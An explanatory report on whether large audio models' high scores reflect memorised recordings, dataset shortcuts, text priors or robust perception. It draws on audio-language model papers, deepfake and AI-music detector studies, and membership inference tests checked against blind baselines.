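# Memorised patterns or robust perception in large audio models

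## How large audio models work and what memorising means

Large audio models are neural networks that take sound as input and produce outputs such as labels, transcripts or answers to questions. Developers train them on millions of clips, some recorded and some generated by computer. Some of these models get nearly every item right on certain synthetic or repetitive sounds, but such a score can have several explanations. The model may have stored its training recordings, or it may depend on a quirk of the dataset. In some tests, the wording of the question gives away the answer. The model may also respond to the sound itself, in a way that would carry over to sounds unlike any in its training data. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the models work and what they are trained on.

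### From waveform to answer

Until recently, most audio systems did one job each. A speech recogniser turns speech into a transcript. A sound classifier scores every label on a fixed list and cannot report anything else. A sound generator turns text into sound. An audio-language model takes sound and text together and answers in text. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, divide such a model into an audio encoder, which turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers), an adapter, and a text backbone, the text-only language model that the developers started from.

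Suppose someone gives a model a ten-second clip of a dog barking three times in a front yard, with traffic in the background, and asks which animal is making the noise. In *Audio Flamingo 3*, Goel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe each step in how their model of the same name, from Nvidia and the University of Maryland, processes audio. The clip starts as a waveform, with 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second, or 160,000 in all. Software converts this into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. To do this, it slides a 25-millisecond window along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step. In the spectrogram, each bark appears as a short bright smear and the traffic as a dull band along the bottom.

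The audio encoder reads the spectrogram and produces 50 vectors per second, which a pooling step reduces to 25. Each of these vectors holds 1,280 numbers and covers 40 milliseconds, so the whole clip becomes about 250 vectors. The adapter then converts them into the format the text backbone uses for words. *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor model, whose adapter is a small two-layer network. The backbone, a language model with seven billion parameters, receives the audio vectors along with the words of the question and produces its answer, "dog", a piece at a time.

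The backbone does not have to use the audio vectors in that last step. It has already learned a lot about sound from text, because people write about sound a great deal. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a siren growing louder as it approaches, a fact that can be learned from text alone. The paper also describes the cascade, a design that uses fewer resources. In a cascade, one model writes a description of the sound and a text-only model answers from that description, without access to anything the description omits.

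Developers rarely train all the parts at once. For Audio Flamingo 3, Goel and colleagues took the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and trained it further to support captions of speech, sounds and music. Next they trained the adapter alone, then the adapter and encoder together, and then the whole model. *FireRedAudio* (2026) explains that training starts with the adapter because its initial values are random, and the noise it passes on could damage the two parts that already work. Lu and colleagues froze the encoder and the backbone throughout and trained only the connector between them.

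Training can leave traces of a recording only in the parts of a model it changes, but an encoder taken from elsewhere may already hold traces of recordings from its earlier training. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) puts Whisper's original training at 680,000 hours of audio. Even a developer with a complete list of its own training clips cannot be sure that a borrowed encoder has never processed a given recording.

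### What "millions of clips" means

For years, AudioSet was the standard large audio collection. Google's *A large-scale dataset of manually annotated audio events* reports 2,084,320 ten-second clips from YouTube, or about 5,800 hours, with labels from a list of 527 kinds of sound. Google looked for candidate clips in videos whose descriptions suggested the right sound ("Dogs Barking for 10 Hours"), then asked a person to confirm it ("Do you hear a Bark?"), as Ellis (2017) explains in *Announcing AudioSet*. Some labels were systematically wrong because raters misunderstood them. For example, they took "Dribble", meant for an uneven flow of water, to mean basketball. Each label also applies to the whole clip and, as *Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) notes, doesn't show when the sound starts or stops. If a clip has one second of barking and nine seconds of traffic, the label "bark" covers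 all ten.

AudioSet also shrinks over time, because Google distributes links rather than recordings and people delete videos. *Listen, Think, and Understand* had access to 1,772,023 of the clips, and the survey *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024) reports that about 18% were gone by March 2024. Two models "trained on AudioSet" may therefore have had different recordings, which makes it harder to establish what either of them stored.

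AudioSet also contains some synthetic sound. *Objects that Sound* (2017) lists sine wave and sound effect among the AudioSet classes it filtered out. A sine wave is synthetic in the strictest sense because a formula produces it. Computers also make synthetic sound by mixing recordings to a script, or by using a generative model to produce new audio. A result on one of these kinds of synthetic sound may not hold for the others.

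Current models use far more data, but the large figures often count pairs of audio and text rather than clips. Goel and colleagues trained their encoder on 13,246,961 such pairs and built a further set of eight million questions and answers. One music dataset in their list supplies 686,000 pairs from 115.5 hours of audio, which is more than one pair for every second of music. Ghosh and colleagues put the whole Audio Flamingo 3 mixture at 48.6 million pairs and 308,000 hours, and their own at roughly 108 million samples and a million hours, or about 114 years of audio.

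A model may also process the same item several times during training. Goel and colleagues used one small set of questions about everyday sounds, 7.4 hours long, eight times in each of two training stages. This repetition gives a network more chance to store particular recordings, and it isn't visible in a headline figure of millions of items.

The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the 108 million captions for the encoder of Audio Flamingo 3. It worked from whatever text came with each clip, such as a transcript or a list of musical attributes, and other audio models supplied that text where it was missing. *Whisper-AuT* also used commercial models to caption its two million sound clips and two million music clips; its other 16 million samples were speech. Language models often write the questions too, though a script wrote 350,000 questions about timing for Audio Flamingo 3, based on what Goel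 and colleagues call synthetic data.

Ghosh and colleagues instructed their question-writing model to "ask and answer as if hearing the audio yourself", although it received only captions of the video, captions of the audio and a transcript. They also warned it that the captions and transcripts may contain invented details. Despite an explicit rule against purely visual details, the model could still see a dog mentioned in the video captions and write a question about barking when the dog was silent. Another language model may also be able to answer some of the questions from text alone, since a language model wrote them that way.

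### Four routes to "dog"

A slightly leading version of the question about the front yard clip is "Which animal is making a noise at the postman?", with the options dog, cat, cow and horse. A model can reach the right answer in at least four ways.

Instance memorisation means storing something specific to one training example, such as a recording or its transcript. A model trained on a clip captioned "a dog barks at a postman" may link the word "dog" to an accidental feature of the recording, such as the exact sound of a passing lorry. That link would not help the model recognise any other dog.

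A model that labels animal sounds may have learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably outside it. For example, most of the barking may come from phone videos shot near a road, while the cats are recorded indoors and the cows in quiet fields. Traffic noise then predicts "dog" rather well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses the equivalent in images, where grass can serve as a sign of a cow. It also treats a student who learns a history book by rote as similar to a shortcut learner. For audio models, it is useful to distinguish shortcuts from memorised recordings, because a shortcut like the traffic rule can work on clips the network has never processed.

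The third possibility is that the model answers from the text alone. Dogs are often associated with postmen, so a text-only model would pick "dog". Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, use the term "text prior" for how far a test can be solved from text alone. They quote a real question that asks for the source of a "moo" sound.

Perception is robust when the model's answer depends on the relevant property of the sound, here the bark, and not on irrelevant ones, such as the volume or the lorry noise, even in unfamiliar recordings. Which properties are irrelevant depends on the question. Volume should not affect the model's answer about which animal is present, but it is good evidence of how far away the animal is.

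All four routes lead to the same word on the original clip, so a scorer that checks only the word gives each route full marks. Testing a thousand items does not help if every item has the same ambiguity. The routes lead to different answers only when someone changes the item. The table shows the answers expected from a hypothetical model that relies on only one route.

| Route | Original clip | New dog clip, same collection | Dog in an unfamiliar setting | Bark replaced by a miaow | No audio |
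|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance memorisation | dog | a guess | a guess | probably still dog | a guess |
| Shortcut (traffic) | dog | usually dog | a guess | dog | a guess |
| Text prior | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Robust perception | dog | dog | dog | cat | a guess |

Testing a model on unfamiliar sounds, often the first remedy people propose, exposes the first two routes but not the text prior, which doesn't depend on the sound. Detecting the text prior requires removing the audio, or changing the sound so that the correct answer changes too.

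A single network can store some recordings and also learn a good general rule for recognising barks. Suppose that one bark in the training data has the caption "a seal". No general rule about barking produces that caption, so a network that reproduces it has probably stored something about the clip, though it may still recognise thousands of other barks correctly. Proof that a network stored a recording therefore does not rule out perception, and a network that answers well on new sounds may still have stored some recordings. The useful question is how much of a particular score comes from stored recordings and how much from general rules.

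### Understanding as something to test

This report uses "genuine understanding" to mean robust perception, a pattern of behaviour that an experiment can show a model lacks. If a model perceives the bark in a recording, swapping the bark for another sound should change its answer about the bark, and swapping the lorry should not. People who ask whether a model "really understands" a sound often want to know something about its inner life, which is a more ambitious question that no listening test can settle.

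The definition does not address whether a model experiences hearing or whether its idea of a dog resembles a person's. Two models could also behave alike through different internal mechanisms, and no finite set of tests covers every sound. These limits seem acceptable for judging what a benchmark score is worth, though perhaps not for other questions.

### The basic tools

An in-distribution test uses items from the same source or generator as the training data. Developers usually make one by setting aside a random part of a collection before training. The test items are new, but they share the training data's microphones, uploader habits and labelling errors, so shortcuts learned in training still work. Even a million new computer-generated sounds are in-distribution if they come from the program that made the training data. An out-of-distribution test keeps the task the same but changes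 a stated condition, such as how the sounds were recorded.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with pictures of stars and moons in which the stars always occupy two corners and the moons the other two. A network could sort these by shape, position or number of white pixels, and testing it on more pictures with the same layout can't reveal which rule it uses. Moving the shapes to different corners tests whether it relies on position, but not whether it relies on white pixels. A description of an "out-of-distribution" test therefore needs to state what was changed.

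Scores also need a baseline for comparison. Chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on questions with four equally likely options and 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions. But if nine in ten clips contain a dog, a program that always answers "yes" when asked whether there is one scores 90%. A blind baseline generalises this idea. It is a simple predictor that lacks the thing being tested, either the audio or the model, and it shows how high a score quirks of the data can produce on their own.

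Some tests produce a graded score rather than an answer, for instance a number that is meant to be higher for clips from the training set than for other clips. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

If two training clips score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other clips score 0.6 and 0.1, the training clip scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Because the AUC is an average, it can miss rare cases. If a model had stored one training clip in a hundred, and the score ranked those clips above everything else but was random for the rest, the AUC would be only 0.505. A value near 0.5 is therefore good evidence against widespread memorising that the score can detect,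 but the model may still have stored some recordings.

The last tool, the linear probe, tests what information the model's internal vectors contain. A researcher leaves the network unchanged, collects its vectors for many clips, and trains a simple classifier on them that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe can separate barks from miaows using the encoder's vectors, the encoder has kept that information, though the text backbone may not use it. When the probe succeeds but the model's answer is wrong, the fault probably lies after the encoder. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out.

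## Why scores on synthetic sounds can be nearly perfect

A computer can generate a million sound files with very little variety among them. Suppose a program makes clips of a beep repeated one to six times, choosing from 24 pitches and 5 durations. These settings allow only 24 × 5 × 6 = 720 different clips. In a million training clips with randomly chosen settings, each of the 720 appears about 1,390 times.

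### Counting beeps with a lookup table

Suppose the task is to say how many beeps a clip contains. A lookup table can do this without counting anything. The developer stores every training clip next to its correct answer, and for each test clip the table returns the answer stored with the identical file. If the test clips are a random sample from the same program, an identical file almost certainly exists, because the chance that a particular clip never came up in a million draws is

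$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{720}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-1390}$$

The table therefore scores 100%. On average, about 5,150 random draws produce all 720 distinct clips at least once, so the other 99.5% of the million clips only repeat them.

If the developer withholds one pitch from training, the table has no entry for any of the 30 clips at that pitch, so it can only guess, and it gets about one in six right. A program that counts separate bursts of energy still gets all 30 right. The table's failure is easy to miss on a test that covers all 24 pitches evenly, because its average is still 23/24 + (1/24 × 1/6), or 96.5%.

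A neural network rarely needs an exact match, so a fairer comparison is a table that returns the answer of the most similar stored clip. For a withheld pitch in the middle of the range, the most similar clip is probably one step higher or lower, with the same duration and number of beeps. This table, too, passes the test without counting. Faint random noise would make all million files unique, but it wouldn't change the table's answers much. To show that the table isn't counting, the developer would have to choose the withheld clips partly by their number of beeps, for example by withholding every clip with five long beeps. The most similar stored clip might then have four or six beeps, and the table's answer would be wrong.

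Recorded barks, unlike synthetic ones, vary with the dog, the distance, the room, the microphone and any background noise. Even if a bark had only ten such properties with ten possible values each, there would be ten billion combinations, and a million recordings could cover at most one in ten thousand of them. An exact lookup table would almost never find a match for a new recording. A model that scores high on new barks must therefore use features that carry over between recordings, although these could include shortcuts such as traffic noise behind the dog.

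Programs that generate speech or music can also produce an endless variety of clips, so exact matching wouldn't work on them. But if all the clips share one feature that reveals the answer, a model can rely on that feature however much the clips differ in other ways.

### Fake speech and the silence before it

The clearest examples come from detectors of machine-made sound, which label a clip as a real recording or a fake. Most are far smaller than an audio-language model and do only this one job, so they are much better evidence of how a near-perfect score can arise than of how often it does in larger models.

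Researchers train many speech detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a public dataset that combines studio recordings of real speakers with fakes from 19 synthesis systems. They usually report an equal error rate, which is the share of real clips the detector rejects when its threshold is set so that it accepts the same share of fakes. Zero is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. A rate above 50% means the detector tends to score fakes as more genuine than real speech.

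Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) that the real recordings in this dataset have much longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the fakes. Speech synthesisers usually produce no silence at either end because their developers trim it from the training data. The team then trained a small network on only the length of each clip's opening silence. This blind baseline, which had no access to the speech itself, reached an equal error rate of 15.1%.

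Larger networks seem to use the same cue. Three common designs had error rates of 5.9%, 7.5% and 8.3% when they received whole clips. When the researchers trimmed the silence or supplied random 2.4-second excerpts, all three had error rates of at least 19%, which is worse than the network that used one number. When the team trained a network on untrimmed clips and trimmed only the test clips, its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

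Some of that loss may occur because trimming removes legitimate evidence along with the misleading duration. Silence in a real recording contains faint room noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may imitate badly. The one-number network is better evidence about duration, since duration was its only input.

Trimming the silence didn't make detectors generalise either. The fakes in the development set come from the same synthesisers as the training fakes, while the evaluation set introduces new ones. One convolutional network trained on trimmed clips had an error rate of 0.7% on the development set and 26.3% on the evaluation set. It had apparently become extremely good at recognising the particular synthesisers used in training.

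The organisers of the next challenge, ASVspoof 2021, included hidden test sets with the non-speech parts removed. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) recounts that the top-ranked systems did worse on these sets, with a larger drop for text-to-speech than for voice conversion. That pattern fits the silence explanation, because voice conversion starts from a real recording and may keep its pauses.

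### Speech from outside the studio

The real speech in every part of ASVspoof 2019 comes from one studio collection. Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, therefore rebuilt twelve detector designs and trained them on ASVspoof. They then tested the detectors on In-the-Wild, a new set of 37.9 hours of real and fake speech of 58 celebrities and politicians, collected online. RawGAT-ST, the best detector on ASVspoof, had an error rate of 1.2% there and 37.2% on In-the-Wild.

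The researchers also tried adding training data from the same collection. They retrained RawNet2, the detector that did best on the online clips, on all of ASVspoof, including the evaluation set. Its error rate on the online clips fell from 33.9% to 33.1%, which they counted as no improvement.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with newer fakes. They gathered 56.5 hours of audio, in 42 languages, that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024 on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. They then ran three published detectors on it without retraining them. The table compares some results from the two projects.

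| Detector | Measure | ASVspoof 2019 | Speech found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | equal error rate | 1.2% | 37.2% (In-the-Wild) |
| RawNet2 | equal error rate | 4.4% | 33.9% (In-the-Wild) |
| AASIST | AUC | 1.00 | 0.43 (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |
| RawNet2 | AUC | 0.99 | 0.53 (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |
| P3 | AUC | 1.00 | 0.58 (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |

An AUC of 0.43 is slightly worse than random guessing. Neither comparison isolates a single cause, because the online clips differ from ASVspoof in speakers, rooms, synthesisers and compression. The 2024 collection is also unusually hard, since people often submitted clips they couldn't judge themselves.

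Its labels also have a weakness. When no original source showed whether audio was real or fake, the team labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of being fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This rule probably inflates the scores of commercial detectors, the best of which reached an AUC of 0.93, but it doesn't obviously explain why three academic detectors fell from near-perfect scores to roughly chance.

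The problem has persisted with newer synthesisers. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight pretrained detectors on recent text-to-speech and voice conversion, with routine post-processing that a clip might undergo before someone posts it. The best detector had an error rate of 28.98%, and many were near chance or below it. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that even Deepfake-Eval-2024 lacks fakes from the synthesisers released in 2024 and 2025. A survey, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), describes unseen generation methods as the hardest problem in the field and warns that machine learning will exploit any flaw in how people build a dataset.

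Using an encoder trained on a huge amount of speech can help considerably with this problem, but it depends on what information the encoder learned to keep. *A robust audio deepfake detection system via multi-view feature* (2024) tested several such encoders as the input stage of a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019. With hand-designed acoustic features, every system had an error rate above 50% on In-the-Wild. Features from HuBERT, a large pretrained speech encoder, lowered this to 27.5%, the best result for any single type of feature. Whisper's features generalised poorly despite the model's huge training set. Whisper learned to transcribe, and a transcript is the same whether a person or a machine produced the speech.

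### A music detector with no silence to exploit

Researchers at the streaming company Deezer took much more care to avoid the dataset flaws that a sceptic might blame for these results. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) worried that if the real music were full of classical pieces and the generated music were mostly pop, a network could learn to recognise classical music. Differences in file format could mislead it in the same way.

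Their solution relied on the fact that many music generators compose in a compressed code and then use a decoder to turn it into a waveform. The team took 25,000 real tracks, compressed each one and rebuilt it with nine decoder settings from four families. Each real track then had nine copies with the same music, file format and bitrate, which differed from the original only in the marks left by the decoder.

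Given 0.8-second excerpts, a simple network with six convolutional layers separated the real tracks from the copies with 99.8% accuracy. It also scored 99.9% on 2,500 excerpts from MusicGen, which generates music from text prompts, although it had never trained on MusicGen's output. This second result is less surprising because MusicGen uses Encodec, one of the decoder families in the training set.

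The researchers then altered the test clips in ways an ordinary user might. The table gives the percentage of clips the network labelled correctly, with a range across each decoder's three settings.

| Change to the clip | Real music | Encodec copies | DAC copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 99.7–100 | 99.3–99.7 |
| Equaliser | 99.7 | 95.1–97.4 | 91.7–93.9 |
| White noise | 99.9 | 23.0–34.9 | 50.3–58.0 |
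| Re-encoding as AAC, 64 kbit/s | 99.7 | 0.8–12.7 | 2.9–7.5 |
| Pitch shift of up to 2 semitones | 99.4 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.7–3.1 |

Random guessing would get about half of the altered copies right, but the network scored 1%, which means that it labelled almost all of them as real. Afchar and colleagues conclude that the network detects the marks of particular decoders and labels everything else as real by default. If so, its excellent scores on real music are weak evidence that it has learned anything about real music. Those scores also raise its overall accuracy, which was still 66.6% with the pitch shift because real clips make up half of the average.

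When the team retrained the network on one decoder setting at a time, the network usually recognised other settings from the same family, but its accuracy on other families was almost always close to zero. For this network, the small number of decoder families mattered more than the variety of the 25,000 songs.

"Shortcut" may not be the right word for a detector's reliance on marks left by a decoder. Unlike the length of an opening silence, which has nothing to do with whether a voice is real, these marks are a direct result of machine production and would be useful to a forensic examiner. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) found that a Deezer detector built on regularly spaced peaks at high frequencies still reached 97.6% balanced accuracy in its standard test, though altered music and music made jointly by people and AI could affect detectors substantially. Such a detector can be useful to a streaming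 service. But shifting a track by two semitones doesn't change whether a machine composed it, so a detector that changes its answer after that shift isn't robust in the sense that matters here.

### Reading notes and hearing them

Some high scores on "synthetic music" come from tests that involve no sound. MIDI is a format that lists the notes of a piece as numbers, including which key the player pressed and when. Middle C is 60, and each semitone up adds one. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks*, Carone, Ripollés and Roman (2025) gave models the same musical questions with either a recording or a MIDI version converted to text.

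They used three tasks. In the rhythm task, the model had to count the drum hits that fall between the beats in each of 20 excerpts and choose one of five levels of syncopation. In the melody task, it had to decide whether the two excerpts in each of 20 pairs were the same tune in different keys. In the chord task, it had to identify each of 44 piano chords as one of four types, after the notes were played together and then one at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no worked examples.

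| Task | Chance | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MIDI / audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash: MIDI / audio | Qwen2.5-Omni: MIDI / audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 20 | 100 / 25 | 95 / 35 | 35 / 20 |
| Melody | 50 | 100 / 95 | 95 / 77 | 20 / 65 |
| Chord | 25 | 100 / 43 | 100 / 32 | 25 / 32 |

In a poster on the same experiment, Carone and colleagues report that the Gemini models scored on average about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on audio than on MIDI. With 20 items, one answer changes a score by five points, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 100 to 25 is too large to dismiss. These are 2025 models, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

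The chord task shows why a model's score on MIDI input can't measure hearing. MIDI represents a C major chord as the numbers 60, 64 and 67. Subtracting the lowest from each leaves 0, 4 and 7, and any chord with that pattern is major. A text-only model can do this arithmetic. With a recording, the model has to identify the notes from a waveform that also contains their overtones before it can subtract.

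In one prompting method, the model only had to write the notes in a fixed format, and a short hand-written program identified the chord. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 100% on MIDI chords this way, compared with 25% when it reasoned for itself, because copying the MIDI note numbers was enough. It scored 7% on recordings, where it had to supply the notes itself.

Clean, computer-rendered sound evidently isn't enough for a high score. In this experiment, a musician played the chords on a keyboard connected to software instruments, and the drums came from an electronic kit. The computer-rendered piano had no traffic or conversation behind it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still identified fewer than half of the chords.

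Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95% on the melody task from recordings, an apparent exception. It may well detect that two tunes match, but Carone and colleagues print a transcription in which it got the tune itself wrong. The first melody begins 67, 72, 67, 65, and the model wrote 55, 51, 55, 58, which falls where the real tune rises. It made the same mistake in the second melody, four semitones higher. The two wrong transcriptions match each other over the notes shown, so a program that compares only intervals would count them as the same melody. The model could therefore give the right answer with a poor grasp of both tunes.

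The recordings come from *The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2025), a larger test by the same three researchers. Gemini Pro succeeded on its basic perception tasks, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 performed at or near chance. In *Music I Care About*, Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026) built questions that a model can receive as audio, as an image of the notation or as a symbolic file. They also ran each question with text alone and with white noise in place of the music, to check that answering requires the music.

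### Synthetic mixtures that are harder than recordings

Some synthetic sounds are harder for models than real ones. For *SCENEBench*, Iyer, Wang and Koyejo (2026) made 4,000 mixtures by laying everyday sounds, such as a siren or a dog, under recordings of conversation. They compared these with 20 real clips from AudioSet that contained speech and a background sound. When asked to describe everything they could detect, five audio-language models mentioned a background sound in an average of 13.6% of the mixtures and 45.0% of the real clips. When given four options, the models picked the right sound 39.6% of the time in the mixtures and 72.0% in the real clips.

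Iyer and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap. In the mixtures, the speech and the background sound play at the same time, whereas in many of the real clips part of the background sound occurs while nobody is speaking. This seems plausible, because in 75% of the wrong descriptions of mixtures, the model had transcribed the speech and ignored everything else.

Another possible explanation is that some of the models may have trained on the clips used for the real-world comparison, since developers often train on AudioSet. With 20 clips, each model's score is also uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, although chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap this large across four of the five models.

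The 13.6% figure probably understates what the models could detect. Audio Flamingo 3 mentioned a background sound in only 20.6% of the mixtures, but chose the right one 74.2% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Much of the information had apparently reached the model, but it tended to describe the speech when the question was open. GPT-4o got 8% on the same multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%. Failure to detect the sounds can't by itself explain a score that far below chance. The scoring counted "unsure" as wrong, so a tendency to give that answer may have lowered the score.

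On other tasks in the same benchmark, the synthetic version was easier. To imitate an approaching object, the researchers raised the volume of a clip steadily from 10% to 100%. When asked directly about movement, the models averaged 36.2% accuracy on these clips and 15.0% on real recordings, in which the changes in loudness are subtler and speech is often present. But accuracy never rose above 10.8% on another set of clips, even though these followed a simple pattern, growing louder and softer in four regular cycles.

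The models scored highest on computer-generated speech. A commercial synthesiser read out English sentences with part of the text translated into another language, and the models were scored on how closely their transcripts matched the text. GPT-4o reached 84.7% for Mandarin and 76.5% for Hindi, compared with 57.5% and 36.8% on recordings of real bilingual speakers. Those speakers mostly used short stretches of English inside another language, so the two tests differ in more than the source of the voice. Still, synthetic speech is clear and nobody talks over it, which ought to help any transcriber.

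Dilip and Abeßer (2025), in *A Three-Level Evaluation Protocol for Acoustic Scene Understanding*, found similar trouble with mixtures. They combined two to six recorded sounds into five-second urban scenes and asked two models to name the sounds from a list of 26. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of named sounds that were present with the share of present sounds that the model named. A perfect score is 1.0. Audio Flamingo 2 scored 0.20 and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.28.

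The models also had to say how many sounds were present. Qwen2.5-Omni was off by an average of 0.43 with two sounds and 3.14 with six. When each count from two to six is weighted equally, its average error was 1.57 and Audio Flamingo 2's was 2.20. Always answering "four" would give a smaller average error of 1.2.

### The conditions for a near-perfect score

Scores on generated sound are nearly perfect mainly when the test clips come from the same generator as the training clips. Retraining a detector on the kind of clips it failed on can raise its score because the test becomes in-distribution, even though the sounds are no easier. After Chandra and colleagues trained the three failing speech detectors on 60% of their online collection, the AUC on the remaining 40% rose to between 0.88 and 0.92. Afchar and colleagues likewise restored high accuracy by retraining on the altered clips or on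 the output of a new decoder.

Retraining has limits, however. Background music still cut the accuracy of the retrained speech detectors by about 18%, although music doesn't change whether a voice is fake. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that adding training data from ASVspoof 5, a later dataset in the series, improved results on some test sets but worsened them on others, including In-the-Wild.

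A shared generator leads to nearly perfect scores only if it has few settings that matter, like the beep program, or leaves a consistent mark that reveals the answer, like the decoders. The generator of the urban scenes has neither property. If each sound in a scene belongs to a different class, the 26 classes allow 313,885 combinations of two to six classes, even before the choice of recordings and their volume, but the whole dataset has only 24,000 clips. A mark left by the mixing software also wouldn't reveal whether a scene contains a siren.

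For models that have not trained on sounds from the generator, synthetic sound helps only if it makes the relevant property clearer, as clean synthetic speech does for transcription. Simple, computer-made sounds can still be difficult, and many audio-language models score close to chance on SonicBench, a test built from them.

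## Testing whether a model has stored particular recordings

Anyone can open the lookup table from the beep example and see which clips it holds, but whatever a neural network keeps of a recording is scattered across its parameters, so researchers have to look for signs of it in the network's behaviour. This is fairly easy when a network reproduces what it stored, as speech recognisers occasionally do with a benchmark's transcripts. An audio-language model that answers "dog" reveals much less. For these models, researchers use membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Researchers call such a test an attack because it can expose private data.

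### Confidence as a sign of familiarity

Training raises the probability that a network gives to its training examples, so it may give them higher probabilities than comparable new ones. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, looked for this difference in Audio Flamingo 3 and in Music Flamingo, a related model for music. The developers of both models document their training data, so the researchers could check whether the attack classified clips correctly. For each of eight datasets, they took 1,000 to 2,500 clips from the official training split as members of the training data and the same number from the test split as non-members.

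Suppose the clip is the dog in the front yard. The model first writes its own description of the audio, always choosing the most probable next piece of text. The researchers then run the model again on the same audio and text, and record the probability it gives to each piece. They score the model's own words because an outside auditor may not have the true caption. The simplest summary of these probabilities is their average negative logarithm:

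$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\text{audio})$$

If the model writes "a dog barks" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, L is 0.34. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, L is 0.88. A lower L means the model is more confident, and the attack assumes that training clips tend to have lower values.

No single measure worked well on every dataset, so Dong and colleagues computed 30 for each clip. One group of measures averages over only the least probable pieces of text, since a single surprising word may indicate that a clip is unfamiliar. Another measure is the gap between the model's first and second choices. A third divides L by the compressed size of the text, to correct for repetitive text that is easy to predict. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then learns which weighted combination of the measures best separates members from non-members.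 The researchers train it on nine tenths of the clips, use it to classify the remaining tenth, and repeat this with a different tenth held out each time until every clip has been classified.

This set-up is generous to the attack. A real auditor would rarely have a thousand clips that were definitely in the training data.

### Telling the files apart without the model

On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the attack on Audio Flamingo 3 reached an AUC of 0.938 (93.8 on the paper's scale of 100). On its own, this score is not strong evidence that the model stored a lot of LibriSpeech, because Dong and colleagues could separate the same clips even better without using either model. They trained three blind baselines: one on metadata such as duration, file size and word count, one on the words of the text, and one on acoustic features such as pitch, energy and the shape of the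 spectrum. The acoustic baseline reached 0.998.

| Dataset | Attack: Audio Flamingo 3 | Attack: Music Flamingo | Blind: metadata | Blind: text | Blind: acoustic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 0.938 | 0.709 | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.998 |
| GigaSpeech (mixed speech) | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM (talks) | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.857 | 0.987 |
| NSynth (instrument notes) | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.527 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
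| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speech) | 0.620 | 0.681 | 0.551 | 0.603 | 0.667 |
| CochlScene (everyday scenes) | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.523 | 0.653 | 0.593 |
| Clotho (captioned sounds) | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.482 |
| SPGISpeech (financial speech) | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.520 |

LibriSpeech's training and test clips evidently differ in ways unrelated to Audio Flamingo 3. The perfect score from metadata probably reflects how someone cut or saved the files. The attack's scores also correlated strongly with the acoustic baseline's across clips (r = 0.78). Audio Flamingo 3 may still have stored some of LibriSpeech, but this comparison can't show that it has.

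*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) had already shown that simple classifiers with no knowledge of the model could reliably separate supposed members from non-members. Audio seems especially exposed to this problem, because microphones, rooms and file preparation can affect every clip in a collection. Dong and colleagues show how severe it can be by comparing training clips from Clotho with training clips from SPGISpeech. All of these clips are members, so a membership test should not distinguish the two groups, but their classifier separated them perfectly.

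GigaSpeech is the only dataset on which the attack clearly beats every baseline for both models. That could be a sign that the models stored its recordings. However, each baseline uses only one kind of evidence, and the attack may combine several. If the three kinds were independent, which they probably aren't, a combined baseline would reach about 0.89, roughly the same as the attack. Dong and colleagues also note that GigaSpeech's training and test splits follow different transcription standards.

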